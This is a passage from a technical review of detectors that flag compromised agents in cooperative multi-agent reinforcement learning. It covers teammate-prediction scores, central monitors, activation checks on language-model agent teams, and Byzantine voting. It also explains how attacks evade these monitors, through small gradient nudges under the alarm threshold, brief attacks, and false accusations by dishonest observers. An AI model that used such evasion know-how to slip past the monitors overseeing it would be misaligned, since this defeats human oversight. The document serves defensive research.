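|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | White-box | 37% / 83% | 88% / 92.5% | 88% / 94% | 91% / 96% |
| Cooperative navigation | Black-box | 37% / 91% | 64% / 95% | 81% / 95% | 100% / 97% |
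| Physical deception | White-box | 28% / 85% | 92% / 92% | 87% / 93% | 84% / 92% |
| Physical deception | Black-box | 32% / 95% | 60% / 97% | 81% / 98% | 100% / 96% |
| StarCraft 3m | White-box | 39% / 91% | 96% / 99% | 92% / 99% | 90% / 98.5% |
| StarCraft 3m | Black-box | 71% / 90% | 61% / 99% | 82% / 85% | 77% / 90% |

Recall is high throughout, but at a 25% attack rate it is below 90% for white-box attacks in the first two environments, contrary to what Lischke and colleagues claim. Precision at that rate is poor. In StarCraft, 61% of the data points flagged under white-box attack were normal. If a quarter of all data points were anomalous, a precision of 39% and a recall of 91% would mean that the monitor flagged about 47% of the normal ones.

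The true false positive rate is uncertain because the proportion of anomalous data points in the tests is unclear. When an attack is active at every step, every data point in the episode is anomalous, and precision should be 100%. Several values in the last column are lower, so the test data probably also included clean episodes. These figures are not comparable with the AUCs of the decentralized detectors, because precision depends heavily on the proportion of anomalous data points and because the monitor classifies data points instead of episodes.

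Lischke and colleagues also compared their monitor with five simpler classifiers, including a binary LSTM alone. Their monitor had the highest recall, which was about 7% better on average in StarCraft. Some gain over the binary LSTM is expected because the second stage can only add flags. It can also add false alarms, which recall does not measure, so comparing recall alone favours the two-stage design.

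### Central detection without labelled attacks

A central monitor does not need labelled attacks if it compares the agents with one another. Murimi (2026) tried this in *BARD-MARL* on simulated traffic lights, with one agent at each junction and between 10% and 30% of the agents compromised. The detector groups all observations into eight typical situations and records which combinations of situation and action each agent moves through. It summarises this record as features, such as how varied the agent's actions are, and adds statistics from the network that selects which neighbours' information the agent uses. Isolation Forest then splits the agents repeatedly at random values of these features and treats those that end up alone after few splits as the most suspicious.

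The AUC for ranking agents was 0.982 in a grid of 100 junctions when 10% of the agents were compromised and each compromised light stayed on one phase. But it averaged only 0.727 over four kinds of attack and three shares of compromised agents, and 0.581 in a grid of 25 junctions. The method works best when there are many similar agents to compare. In the StarCraft battle MMM, the team's only healer would probably look like an outlier even when it isn't compromised. A predictor avoids this by comparing the healer with its own past behaviour.

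Murimi also tried cutting communication with the agents the detector flagged. This did not meet the success criteria set in advance, and in one condition it significantly harmed traffic.

A monitor with access to the agents' internals could check their activations, the numbers computed inside their networks, instead of their actions. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for teams of language-model agents, flagging agents whose final-layer activations differed too much from an average taken from clean runs. Their method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 when the agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked asynchronously. Methods that model the communication between agents scored 0.72 and 0.38 in the same two settings.

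### What centralization gains and costs

A central monitor's main advantage is information the observer lacks. If it receives the target's observations, it doesn't have to average over everything the target might have seen. It could also run a copy of the target's policy and check whether the target takes the same action. This check would immediately reveal an adversary that overwrites the actions of a deterministic policy, but not one that falsifies the observations, because the copy would receive the same false observations and choose the same harmful action.

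Kazari and colleagues (2023) object to central monitoring mainly because collecting data from every agent takes a lot of resources and may not be feasible in a decentralized team. A drone swarm, for example, would have to transmit all its sensor readings continuously. The monitor would also be a single point of failure, since an adversary that disabled it or cut its connections would leave the whole team unprotected.

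### Checking only one's own observations

The least demanding alternative is the detector from the first section that checks only an agent's own observations. It requires no communication and no predictors of teammates. Kazari and colleagues tested it as a baseline in their 2025 paper.

Each agent sorts its observations from clean episodes by the action it took in response, compresses each one to 30 features, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each group. During operation, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new observation to the nearest Gaussian and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Because the original method requires discrete actions, Kazari and colleagues divided each action dimension into three intervals.

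This detector's AUC against the action attack was only 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. Against random actions it was 0.5 in both, no better than guessing, even though random actions lowered the average team reward in Multiwalker from −12.7 to −75.6. The AUC was also 0.5 against the gradient-based attack, and between 0.51 and 0.55 against detector-aware attacks.

The adaptation may partly explain the poor performance. Three intervals per dimension allow up to 81 groups in Multiwalker and 243 in Tag, and an abnormal observation looks normal if it is close to any one of them. The method also examines each observation separately, so it can't recognize an unusual sequence of ordinary observations.

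A better version would still not identify which agent is compromised. If a Multiwalker robot detects that the package is tilting abnormally, any of the other four robots could be responsible. The compromised robot can't be relied on to report itself either, because its sensors may still be working properly while an adversary overwrites its actions.

### One predictor for every pair

In the decentralized design, each agent scores every teammate it can observe. If all $N$ agents can observe one another, the team needs a predictor for each ordered pair, or $N(N-1)$ predictors, which is 20 for a team of five and 90 for a team of ten. The team needs fewer when agents observe only their immediate neighbours, as in Multiwalker and Pistonball. Five robots in a row need 8 predictors, and ten pistons need 18.

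The 2023 experiments needed only some of these predictors, because Kazari and colleagues chose one agent as the victim in each scenario and gave each of the others a single predictor. The reported false positive rates therefore appear to count only false alarms about that one agent. A deployed team would have to check every agent. If each of the ten agents in MMM had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in a clean episode, independently of the others, 9.6% of clean episodes would include at least one false alarm.

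All observers can share one predictor for each target, which lowers the total from $N(N-1)$ to $N$, or from 90 to 10 in a team of ten. Kazari and colleagues note that this requires all agents' observations to have the same number of entries and some symmetry between them. In a row of pistons, for example, each piston receives the same kind of image of its surroundings. Sharing would not work between a drone with a camera and one with radar.

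Kazari and colleagues tested shared predictors in all four continuous environments. Against the action attack, the AUC never changed by more than 0.002. Against random actions, it stayed the same in Multiwalker and Pistonball, fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag and rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm. They attribute the improvements to more training data, since a shared network learns from every observer's history. But with 500 attacked and 500 clean episodes, the changes in Tag and World Comm could each be due to chance. The results suggest that sharing does little or no harm in these environments.

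Sharing predictors reduces training time and the memory needed for the networks, but not the number of forecasts. Each observer has its own history, so it still has to run the network separately for each target at every step. Ten agents that all observe one another would compute 90 forecasts per step. Shared predictors may also make the observers' mistakes more alike, which matters when the team combines their verdicts.

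### Combining the observers' verdicts

Kazari and colleagues propose two rules for deciding whether a target is compromised when several observers check it. Under the first, an alarm from any one observer is enough. Under the second, at least $u$ observers must raise an alarm, where $u > 1$. They tested only the first rule.

In a team of ten, each target has nine observers. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy target during an episode, and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least one of them does so is

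$$1 - 0.99^9 \approx 8.6\%.$$

The probability that at least two do so is

$$1 - 0.99^9 - 9 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^8 \approx 0.3\%.$$

Requiring a second alarm thus makes false alarms about 25 times rarer, but it also makes attacks harder to detect. If each observer has only a 20% chance of noticing a subtle attack, and the observers are again independent, the any-one rule detects it in 87% of episodes and the at-least-two rule in 56%.

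This comparison puts the at-least-two rule at a disadvantage because it uses the same thresholds for both rules. To keep the team's false positive rate at 1%, each observer could have a false positive rate of only 0.11% under the any-one rule, but 1.7% under the at-least-two rule. The at-least-two rule therefore allows more sensitive thresholds. It is likely to work better when many observers have moderate evidence, while the any-one rule is likely to work better when a single well-placed observer has strong evidence.

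It is unrealistic to treat the nine observers' errors as independent, because they all score the same actions. If a healthy Marine does something rare, its score may drop for every teammate at once. The observers also share the same battle, so an unusual turn of events can make all their forecasts worse. If they always erred in the same episodes, the false positive rate would be 1% under either rule. Depending on how the errors overlap, the rate can range from 1% to 9% under the any-one rule and from 0% to 4.5% under the at-least-two rule.

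Engineers can calibrate the whole rule on clean episodes instead of guessing. The section on thresholds described this for the any-one rule, where the observer with the most anomalous score in each episode determines the result. If all observers use the same threshold, the only change for the at-least-two rule is that engineers record the second-ranked observer's score instead.

The second rule can also leave some agents unprotected. A piston at the end of the row has only one neighbour, so it can never receive two alarms. One observer per agent is enough for the any-one rule, but the second rule needs at least $u$ observers per agent.

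### Dishonest observers

The victim also observes its teammates, and the team may not be able to trust its verdicts. The threat model in the two papers gives the adversary control of the victim's actions but doesn't cover false accusations. In their experiments, Kazari and colleagues counted only the other agents' alarms. A real team could not do this because it would not know which agent was the victim.

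Under the any-one rule, a single dishonest agent could get any healthy teammate flagged. If flagged agents are removed, the adversary could dismantle the team through false accusations alone. It could also accuse any agent that accused it, and the rule would then flag both. These are deductions from the rule, which neither paper tests.

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with sensors that send false reports. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) models several sensors reporting to a control centre, which tries to detect a change in the environment as soon as possible. A faulty, or "Byzantine", sensor may report anything. If the centre applies CUSUM to the sum of the reports, a single Byzantine sensor can push the total over the threshold when nothing has changed, by reporting steadily high values. The centre can only respond by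 raising the threshold, which delays real alarms by a similar factor.

With one dishonest sensor, the detection delay grows in proportion to the average time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. For nine sensors, Bayraktar and Lai's bounds imply a delay of at least 36% of that average time. If false alarms must be limited to one in 10,000 time units on average, detecting a real change may take 3,600 time units or more.

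In their solution, each sensor runs its own CUSUM, and the centre ignores the first alarm and acts on the second. A single dishonest sensor can supply only one alarm, so at least one of the two must come from an honest sensor. With this rule, the delay again grows logarithmically. If up to $M$ sensors may be dishonest, the centre waits for $M+1$ alarms, which works as long as fewer than half of the sensors are dishonest.

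*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) gives the limits in more detail. The number of alarms required must be greater than $M$, or the dishonest sensors could cause a false alarm alone. It must also be no greater than the number of honest sensors that can detect the change, or the dishonest ones could block a real alarm by staying silent. Dishonest sensors do the most harm by always raising an alarm early, to cause false alarms, or by never raising one, to delay detection.

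Applied to nine observers with an individual false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, this gives the following rates for wrongly flagging a healthy target:

| Alarms required | All nine honest | One always accuses the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.3% |

One dishonest observer effectively reduces the number of alarms needed to flag a teammate by one. If two alarms are required, it cannot get a teammate wrongly flagged on its own, but one mistaken alarm about that teammate from any of the other eight observers is then enough.

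To tolerate $M$ dishonest observers in the worst case, a team needs at least $2M+1$ observers per target, of which $M+1$ are honest and able to notice the attack. Tolerating one dishonest observer therefore requires three observers per target. Each of Tag's three predators has only two observers, and a piston never has more than two, so neither team could protect itself against a false accuser by voting. A team of ten in which everyone observes everyone could tolerate up to four dishonest observers per target.

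Counting alarms also ignores how strong each observer's evidence is. Fellouris and colleagues propose adding only the $L$ smallest CUSUM totals. Suppose four honest observers have totals of 6, 5, 5 and 4, and a fifth, dishonest one reports 1,000. The sum of all five is 1,020, but the sum of the four smallest is 20, so the exaggerated report has no effect. If the dishonest observer reports 0 instead, the sum of the four smallest falls only to 14.

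When false alarms must be very rare, this method can be much faster than counting alarms. If one of nine sensors is dishonest and the other eight can all detect the change, the theoretical delay is seven times shorter. But with three sensors, one of them dishonest, waiting for two alarms is better. Simulations by Fellouris and colleagues confirmed both rankings.

These guarantees assume that the honest sensors' measurements are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Neither assumption holds when teammates score the same target with learned predictors. The logical limits on the number of alarms still apply, but the calculated delays do not.

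Counting votes also requires a central component or at least some communication. Research on robot teams shows how to do this without a central component. In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), each robot forms an opinion of the others from their wireless signals and compares it with its neighbours' opinions until the honest robots agree on which robots to trust. *Dynamic Crowd Vetting* (2023) extends this to moving robots that meet different neighbours over time. Each robot first decides which neighbours to trust, then takes a majority vote among their opinions and its own. In principle, agents could exchange anomaly scores in the same way, but these schemes rely on evidence from the wireless signals, which an action-based detector doesn't have.

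That extra evidence matters most when honest members are in the minority and voting alone would fail. *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2023) describes a central system that uses communication signals to estimate which robots are legitimate. Even with a dishonest majority, the system reduced the probability of a wrong decision to about 30%, which is better than random guessing but too high for deciding whether to remove a teammate.

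### Two victims at once

In the 2025 paper, Kazari and colleagues also tested the detector with two victims, in Multiwalker and Pistonball. They expected it to work because each predictor learns one target's behaviour from clean episodes, and each target has its own score. They counted an attack as detected only when the observers had flagged both victims.

| Environment | Attack | Reward, one victim | Reward, two victims | AUC, two victims |
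|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Action attack | −107.6 | −109.6 | 0.998 |
| Multiwalker | Random actions | −75.6 | −96.0 | 0.997 |
| Pistonball | Action attack | 83.1 | 75.8 | 0.997 |
| Pistonball | Random actions | 202.1 | 180.6 | 0.983 |

Detection remained almost perfect with two victims. The AUC dropped most for random actions in Pistonball, where it had been 0.997 with a single victim. In Multiwalker, adding a second victim did little to increase the damage from the action attack, probably because one hostile robot is usually enough to make the team drop the package.

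Kazari and colleagues explain the result by saying that one agent's score does not depend on the other agents' actions, but this is true only of the final calculation. The forecast depends on the observer's history, which can be changed by any agent that affects what the observer sees. Two victims could disturb that history more than one and make the forecasts less reliable. The attacks in these two environments were easy to detect even with one victim, so the test was unlikely to reveal such an effect. Tag and World Comm, where random actions were already hard to detect, would have been a harder test.

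Two victims can also deprive each other of honest observers. If the adversary controls the piston at the end of the row and the one next to it, no honest agent observes the end piston. But in a team of ten where everyone observes everyone, each victim would still have eight honest observers.

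## Detection results in StarCraft and particle environments

Both detectors separate attacked episodes from clean ones almost perfectly when a trained adversary controls the victim's actions. In each paper's main results, its own detector has an AUC of at least 0.979 against this attack. However, these results come from small simulated tasks, and some of the figures are hard to compare.

### Discrete actions

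For the 2023 tests, Kazari and colleagues trained the StarCraft and Tag teams with QMIX and the Level-Based Foraging teams with MAA2C. In MAA2C, each agent learns a policy directly, while a critic network with access to the whole team's information estimates future rewards. They attacked one agent in each team and ran the detector on its teammates, averaging the scores from the start of the episode. They evaluated 400 episodes for each attack and counted an alarm from any teammate as a detection.

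The action attack used a single-agent learning algorithm, trained for 20,000 episodes to find the victim actions that most reduced the team reward. The observation attack followed Lin and colleagues' method.

| Environment | AUC, action attack | AUC, observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2s3z | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft MMM | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

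In the StarCraft battles, almost every attacked episode scored as more anomalous than every clean one. In Tag, the scores put 2% of pairs of attacked and clean episodes in the wrong order under the action attack and 4% under the observation attack. In Foraging, the figure for the observation attack was 13%.

Kazari and colleagues don't explain why the observation attack was harder to detect. One likely reason is that the adversary can't directly choose the victim's action and has to search for a falsified observation that leads to the action it wants. If the search fails, the victim may act as it normally would. A Foraging observation also contains far fewer numbers than a StarCraft one, so the adversary has fewer values to alter.

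In MMM, where battles can last 150 steps, the observers needed fewer than 10 steps on average to detect either attack with a false positive rate close to zero. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the episode, they needed about 20 steps or fewer.

Relative to episode length, detection took longer in Tag, where episodes last 25 steps, than in StarCraft. Kazari and colleagues attribute this to differences in how strongly the predictor favors particular actions. In StarCraft, if the predictor gives the likeliest action a probability of 0.9 and the victim takes one with a probability of 0.001, that step scores −6.8, which may be enough to raise an alarm on its own. In the first few steps of Tag, the predictor gives all five actions almost equal probabilities, so none of them scores far below 0.

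These early steps also delay later detection because they stay in the average. Suppose the first four steps of a Tag episode score 0 whatever the victim does, each later attacked step scores −1, and the threshold is −0.5. After $n$ steps the average is $-(n-4)/n$, which first falls below −0.5 at step 9. The observer therefore needs five informative steps to detect the attack, and by then more than a third of the episode is over.

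This also explains why a random starting time hardly changed the true and false positive rates in Tag, although it changed them considerably in MMM. When an adversary skips the first few steps of a Tag episode, the observers lose no chance to detect it, because they could not have noticed it in those steps anyway.

### Continuous actions

In the 2025 tests, Kazari and colleagues trained the Multiwalker and Pistonball teams with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update changes the policy. For Tag and World Comm they used Ape-X DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy from experience that many copies of the team collect in parallel. They again made one agent the victim and counted an alarm from any observer as a detection. They ran 500 episodes for each attack and 500 without one, using the same thresholds for all observers. They trained the action attack's adversary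 for 20,000 episodes and kept its most harmful policy. They did not repeat the observation attack.

The table shows the AUC of three detectors against the action attack: the Gaussian detector with CUSUM, the Gaussian detector with a window average instead, and the categorical detector from 2023, which used three intervals per action dimension.

| Environment | Classes in the categorical detector | Gaussian with CUSUM | Gaussian with window average | Categorical with window average |
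|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 81 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.972 |
| Tag | 243 | 0.993 | 0.97 | 0.948 |
| World Comm | 19,683 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.821 |
| Pistonball | 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.758 |

The Gaussian detector did better in all four environments. The smallest gap in AUC was 0.024, in Multiwalker. With 500 episodes of each kind, an AUC of 0.972 has a standard error of about 0.005, so even this gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation between episodes. The table doesn't rule out chance variation in training, though, because it gives one figure per environment, with no spread across teams, predictors or adversaries trained from different random seeds.

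The detector in the middle Gaussian column averages its scores, as the categorical detector does, so the two differ mainly in the predicted distribution. In World Comm and Pistonball, changing the distribution accounts for most of the gap, lowering the AUC by 0.15 and 0.23 respectively, while dropping CUSUM lowers it by less than 0.03. In Multiwalker and Tag, both changes have small effects.

The categorical detector probably struggled for opposite reasons in the two environments where it did worst. In World Comm, it had too many classes. The predictors had half a million training examples, only about 25 per class. Most combinations of intervals were probably rare or absent, so the network had little data for estimating their probabilities.

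In Pistonball, the categorical detector had too few classes. Suppose a healthy piston would move by about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the adversary moves it by 1. Both movements fall in the top interval, from 1/3 to 1, so the categorical score is 0, the most normal value possible. The Gaussian score, by contrast, is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5/0.1)^2 = -12.5$. Random actions often fall in a different interval from the healthy action, which may be why the three-class detector had an AUC of 0.970 against them.

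Finer intervals are impractical in World Comm but not in Pistonball, where 50 intervals would need only 50 outputs. A categorical detector with finer intervals might have closed much of the gap there. The Pistonball result is therefore evidence against using three intervals, but only weak evidence against categorical prediction.

The categorical detector has a single threshold, while the Gaussian detector has two, one for scores that are too high and one for scores that are too low. The Gaussian detector's AUC depends on how the two thresholds change together along the ROC curve, which the paper doesn't specify. If Kazari and colleagues used the test episodes to choose the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, the Gaussian AUCs would be slightly too high.

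At a very low false positive rate, the Gaussian detector caught the most harmful attacks in fewer than five steps on average, and almost immediately in Multiwalker. Even a delay this short may be too long, because a robot team might drop its package within a few steps of an attack.

### Comparing delays and AUCs

The two papers calculate detection delay differently. The 2023 paper treats an undetected episode as if it were detected at its last step, while the 2025 paper averages the delay over only the episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

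Suppose 100 episodes of 25 steps each are attacked from the start, and the observers raise an alarm after 4 steps in 90 of them and never in the other 10. The delay is 4 steps by the 2025 definition and $(90 \times 4 + 10 \times 25)/100 = 6.1$ steps by the 2023 one. If the episodes lasted 150 steps, the 2023 figure would rise to 18.6, while the 2025 figure would still be 4.

The 2025 definition can make a worse detector look faster. Suppose a detector catches half of the attacks after 2 steps and the other half after 20, for an average delay of 11 steps. A stricter threshold that misses all the slow cases but leaves the fast ones unchanged would lower the average to 2. Under the 2023 definition, the delay in a 25-step game would instead rise from 11 to 13.5. A delay measured by the 2025 definition is informative only alongside the share of attacks detected at the same threshold.

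The definition of delay makes little difference when the detector misses almost no attacks, as in MMM. It matters more in Tag, where the 2023 detector missed more attacks, so the two papers' delays are not directly comparable there.

The Tag AUCs from 2023 and 2025 aren't directly comparable because the task changed. A predator chooses one of five actions in the 2023 version and sets five continuous values in the 2025 version. The algorithms used to train the teams and the adversaries also changed. The categorical detector scored 0.980 on the 2023 version. On the 2025 version, it scored 0.948 and the Gaussian detector scored 0.993. The differences between the 2023 and 2025 scores therefore don't measure how much a Gaussian forecast helps or how much dividing actions into intervals hurts.

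Two detectors with the same high AUC can also perform very differently when false alarms must be rare. Suppose that both have an AUC of 0.98:

- The first ranks 98% of attacked episodes above every clean one and the other 2% below every clean one. It can detect 98% of attacks without a single false alarm.
- The second ranks 2% of clean episodes above every attacked one and the other 98% below every attacked one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detects nothing.

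The AUC does set a minimum. Let $t$ be the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of $f$. The curve never falls as the false positive rate rises, so the area to the left of $f$ is at most $ft$, and the area to the right is at most $1-f$. Therefore $\text{AUC} \le ft + 1 - f$, or

$$t \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{f}.$$

An AUC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least about 90% of attacks on the test episodes at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector reaches this AUC for the observation attack in the two StarCraft battles, as does the Gaussian detector in Pistonball. The guarantee drops to 50% for an AUC of 0.995, as in World Comm, and to 30% for 0.993, as in the continuous version of Tag. For 0.980, as in the 2023 version, there is no guarantee. Real ROC curves are usually better than these worst cases, but an operator should check the detection rate at the intended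 threshold before relying on the AUC.

### How predictable the StarCraft maps are

The best results in 2023 came from StarCraft, where every battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same places. *SMACv2*, the successor benchmark, was a response to how predictable this makes the original maps. *SMACv2* trained two kinds of policy on those maps. A closed-loop policy received the usual observations, while an open-loop policy received only the time step and the agent's identity. The open-loop policy could therefore only learn which actions to take at each step, without reacting to the battle.

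With MAPPO, the open-loop policies did as well as the closed-loop ones on several maps, including 2s3z, one of the two maps in the 2023 detector tests. On other maps they did worse but still won often. With either MAPPO or QMIX, the developers could train a good open-loop policy on all but four of the maps they tried.

This does not prove that the QMIX team in the detector tests ignored its observations on 2s3z. A second experiment in *SMACv2* is more relevant because it used trained QMIX teams. A new network had to predict the original team's value estimates with every feature of the observations and the full state hidden. Its error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of the episode and peaked at about 15%, not much higher than with nothing hidden. This suggests that battles on the original maps unfold in much the same way each time, but the estimates are for the whole team,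 so they don't directly show that each agent's actions were equally predictable.

If a healthy Zealot always advances for the first six steps and then attacks, a predictor can learn that sequence from the time step, without learning how the Zealot responds to its enemies. Its predictions would be confident, and a victim that left the sequence would be detected immediately. But the same predictor might fail if the battle began from a slightly different position. A simple control would be to train a second predictor on the time step alone and compare the AUCs, but Kazari and colleagues don't report one.

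The original maps also help the observer because units see far and start close together, so teammates share most of the information that matters. According to *SMACv2*, teammates see little that an agent needs to know but cannot see itself. An observer can therefore reconstruct most of the target's situation, which a sharp forecast requires.

The open-loop experiments covered only StarCraft, so they don't directly affect the results in the other environments. Multiwalker's episodes, for example, are less repetitive because its sensors are noisy. AUCs were lower in Tag and Foraging, which is consistent with the detector working best where behaviour is most predictable, but these tasks differ from StarCraft in many other ways.

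### SMACv2 and newer attacks

In the new benchmark, the units and starting positions change each episode. The game draws each unit from three types and either places the two armies as mirror images or surrounds the team with enemies. Each type has its own sight and attack range. Open-loop policies failed on every map. Hiding all features raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value on the maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the original maps.

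Predicting a teammate's actions would be harder here. The teammate might be a Marine in one episode and a healer in the next, so the prediction would have to depend on the unit type the observer sees. Healthy behaviour would also vary more. QMIX and MAPPO teams won only about half of their battles when the armies were equal, so the clean episodes would include many defeats.

An extended version of the benchmark deliberately hides information. In its recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, even if that enemy later comes within range of the others. If the target spotted the enemy first, an observer might see the target turn and fire at what appears to be empty ground. The target is healthy, but the observer has no way to predict this behaviour.

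Forecasts on these maps would probably be flatter and the AUC lower. Some attacks might still be obvious, because a Stalker that abandons its team at the start of a battle would look odd with almost any army. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a teammate-prediction detector on SMACv2, so the size of the drop is unknown. Related work regularly uses the benchmark. For instance, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it alongside the original maps and Foraging to test teams trained to withstand attacks.

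Published work also appears not to have tested such a detector against several newer attacks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes one that requires no access to the agents' actions, rewards or networks. The adversary records the team's observations and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. It then adds small errors to the observations to make these predictions as wrong as possible. For example, two StarCraft units might each see a different enemy as the weakest and split their fire.

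Andam and colleagues tested this attack on 22 tasks, including three original StarCraft maps and three from SMACv2. On one map of each kind, it did nearly as much damage as an attack with full access to the agents' networks. Preparing it took as few as 1,000 recorded steps. The standard form falsifies every agent's observations, but the attack remained strong when it targeted at least half of the agents.

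This attack would test the detectors in a way the one-victim experiments did not. Predicting a teammate's action relies on the overlap between observations that the attack destroys, and the observers' own inputs would also be false. If a unit sees one enemy as the weakest, it may expect its teammate to fire at that enemy and give the teammate a low score for choosing another. The detector might therefore register a problem but flag many agents at once. This is speculative, as Andam and colleagues leave detection and defences to future work.

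A second new attack targets one agent and then the agents that help it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example on 2s3z in which the adversary attacks one unit at step 5 and other units between steps 6 and 8, and the QMIX team later loses. Such a brief attack gives the observers only a few abnormal actions per victim to score. The whole-episode average would then recover during the normal steps that follow, so an observer that did not raise an alarm quickly might never raise one.

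The closest recent evaluation uses a different kind of detector. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, look for the agent in which a failure began. They calculate how sharply each policy reacts to a small change $\eta$ in its observation $o$. If $J(o)$ is the negative log-probability of the agent's currently preferred action, the measure is

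$$\mathcal{L} = J(o + \eta) - \left[J(o) + \nabla J(o)^\top \eta\right],$$

the part of the change in $J$ that a straight-line approximation misses. A value well outside the range from fault-free episodes indicates that the policy has become unstable. The first agent to cross its threshold is the initial suspect.

The suspected agent may be the wrong one, because a sensitive teammate can become unstable before the agent that disturbed it. A second stage uses a critic to calculate how strongly each agent's actions affect the others, and traces the disturbance back to its source. The method identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, in tests with 500 episodes of a particle environment and 100 of StarCraft II. These percentages are not comparable with an AUC, because they measure how often the method finds the source of a failure, not how well it separates attacked episodes from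 clean ones. The method also needs each agent's policy network and a critic, which a deployed teammate would not normally have.

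## Harmful behaviour the score misses

Kazari and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that an attack can escape their detector, even partly, only if it does very little harm. If so, operators can ignore the attacks the detector misses. The results for the action attack support this conclusion, since that attack does the most damage and the detector's AUC for it is above 0.99 in every environment, but several less harmful attacks do not fit the conclusion.

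### Damage and detectability side by side

The table compares the team's average reward with the detectors' AUCs for random actions and for the gradient-based attack, which nudges each action in a harmful direction. The damage column gives the reward loss as a percentage of the loss under the action attack.

| Environment | Attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Damage | Gaussian AUC | Categorical AUC |
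|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Random | −12.7 | −75.6 | 66% | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| Multiwalker | Gradient | −12.7 | −42.7 | 32% | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag | Random | 101.8 | 68.1 | 91% | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| Tag | Gradient | 101.8 | 90.4 | 31% | 0.653 | 0.858 |
| World Comm | Random | 37.6 | 30.4 | 66% | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| World Comm | Gradient | 37.6 | 34.7 | 27% | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball | Random | 228.6 | 202.1 | 18% | 0.997 | 0.970 |
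| Pistonball | Gradient | 228.6 | 215.1 | 9% | 0.581 | 0.554 |

Pistonball fits the claim. The Gaussian detector did little better than guessing against gradient-based changes, but the team lost only 6% of its reward.

In Tag, random actions cut the reward from 101.8 to 68.1, almost as far as the trained action attack, which cut it to 64.9. But random actions were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.843 compared with 0.993 for the action attack. In Multiwalker, gradient-based changes lowered the reward from −12.7 to −42.7, and the AUC was only 0.674.

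Kazari and colleagues describe the loss from random actions in World Comm as negligible, but the team lost 19% of its reward, two-thirds of what it lost under the action attack. The gradient-based attack in the same environment did less than half as much damage and was much easier to detect, which is the opposite of what their claim implies.

The previous section derived the smallest share of attacks, $t$, that a given AUC guarantees at a false positive rate of $f$. There is also a largest possible share. By similar reasoning, the area under the curve is at least $t(1-f)$, and therefore

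$$t \le \frac{\text{AUC}}{1-f}.$$

At a false positive rate of 1%, the Gaussian detector must miss at least 15% of the random-action episodes in Tag and at least 32% of the gradient-based attacks in Multiwalker. It probably misses many more. If attacked and clean episodes had normally distributed scores with the same spread, the detector would catch only 18% of the random-action episodes in Tag and 5% of the gradient-based attacks in Multiwalker, compared with 87% for the action attack in Tag.

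The average rewards don't rule out that the attacks the detector misses are harmless. In Multiwalker, dropping the package brings a large penalty, so the gradient-based attack may do no harm in most episodes and cause a fall in the rest. If the detector caught mainly the episodes with falls, the attacks it missed would be harmless. Checking this would require comparing reward and score episode by episode, but the paper gives only averages.

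### Why small nudges escape

The Gaussian score depends on the square of the distance from the predicted mean, so small changes have very little effect on it. Suppose an adversary shifts each of a target's $d$ action dimensions by $\delta$ predicted standard deviations, and that the dimensions are independent. The average score falls by $d\delta^2/2$. Since a healthy score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, the shift in standard deviations is

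$$\frac{d\delta^2/2}{\sqrt{d/2}} = \delta^2\sqrt{d/2}.$$

For a Multiwalker robot, whose actions have four dimensions, a nudge of half a standard deviation shifts the score by 0.35. This is below the slack of 0.5, so the shift would never accumulate. Halving the nudge would reduce the shift to a quarter, but the damage may not shrink as much, because every nudge is in a direction chosen to do harm.

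Changing the slack does not solve the problem. Across the three values Kazari and colleagues tried, the AUC for the gradient-based attack ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 in Multiwalker and from 0.63 to 0.65 in Tag.

In Tag, the categorical detector was far better at detecting these nudges, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.653 for the Gaussian detector. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a nudge too small to change the Gaussian score much can still move an action into a different interval, where the categorical score may be much lower. The way the detectors combine scores over time cannot explain the gap, because the Gaussian detector's AUC fell to 0.57 when it averaged its scores over a window, as the categorical detector does.

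However, a detector that records the exact action has more information than one that records only its interval, so the Gaussian forecast is probably a poor fit for healthy behaviour in Tag. It may peak between the target's two likely actions, as it did in the corridor example. If those actions are forces of −0.4 and 0.4 and an adversary changes 0.4 to 0.3, the Gaussian score rises from −0.5 to −0.28, which looks more normal. With three intervals, 0.3 falls in the middle one, where the target almost never acts, so its categorical score is very low. If the adversary changed 0.4 to 0.5 instead, the action would stay in the same interval and the categorical score would still be 0.

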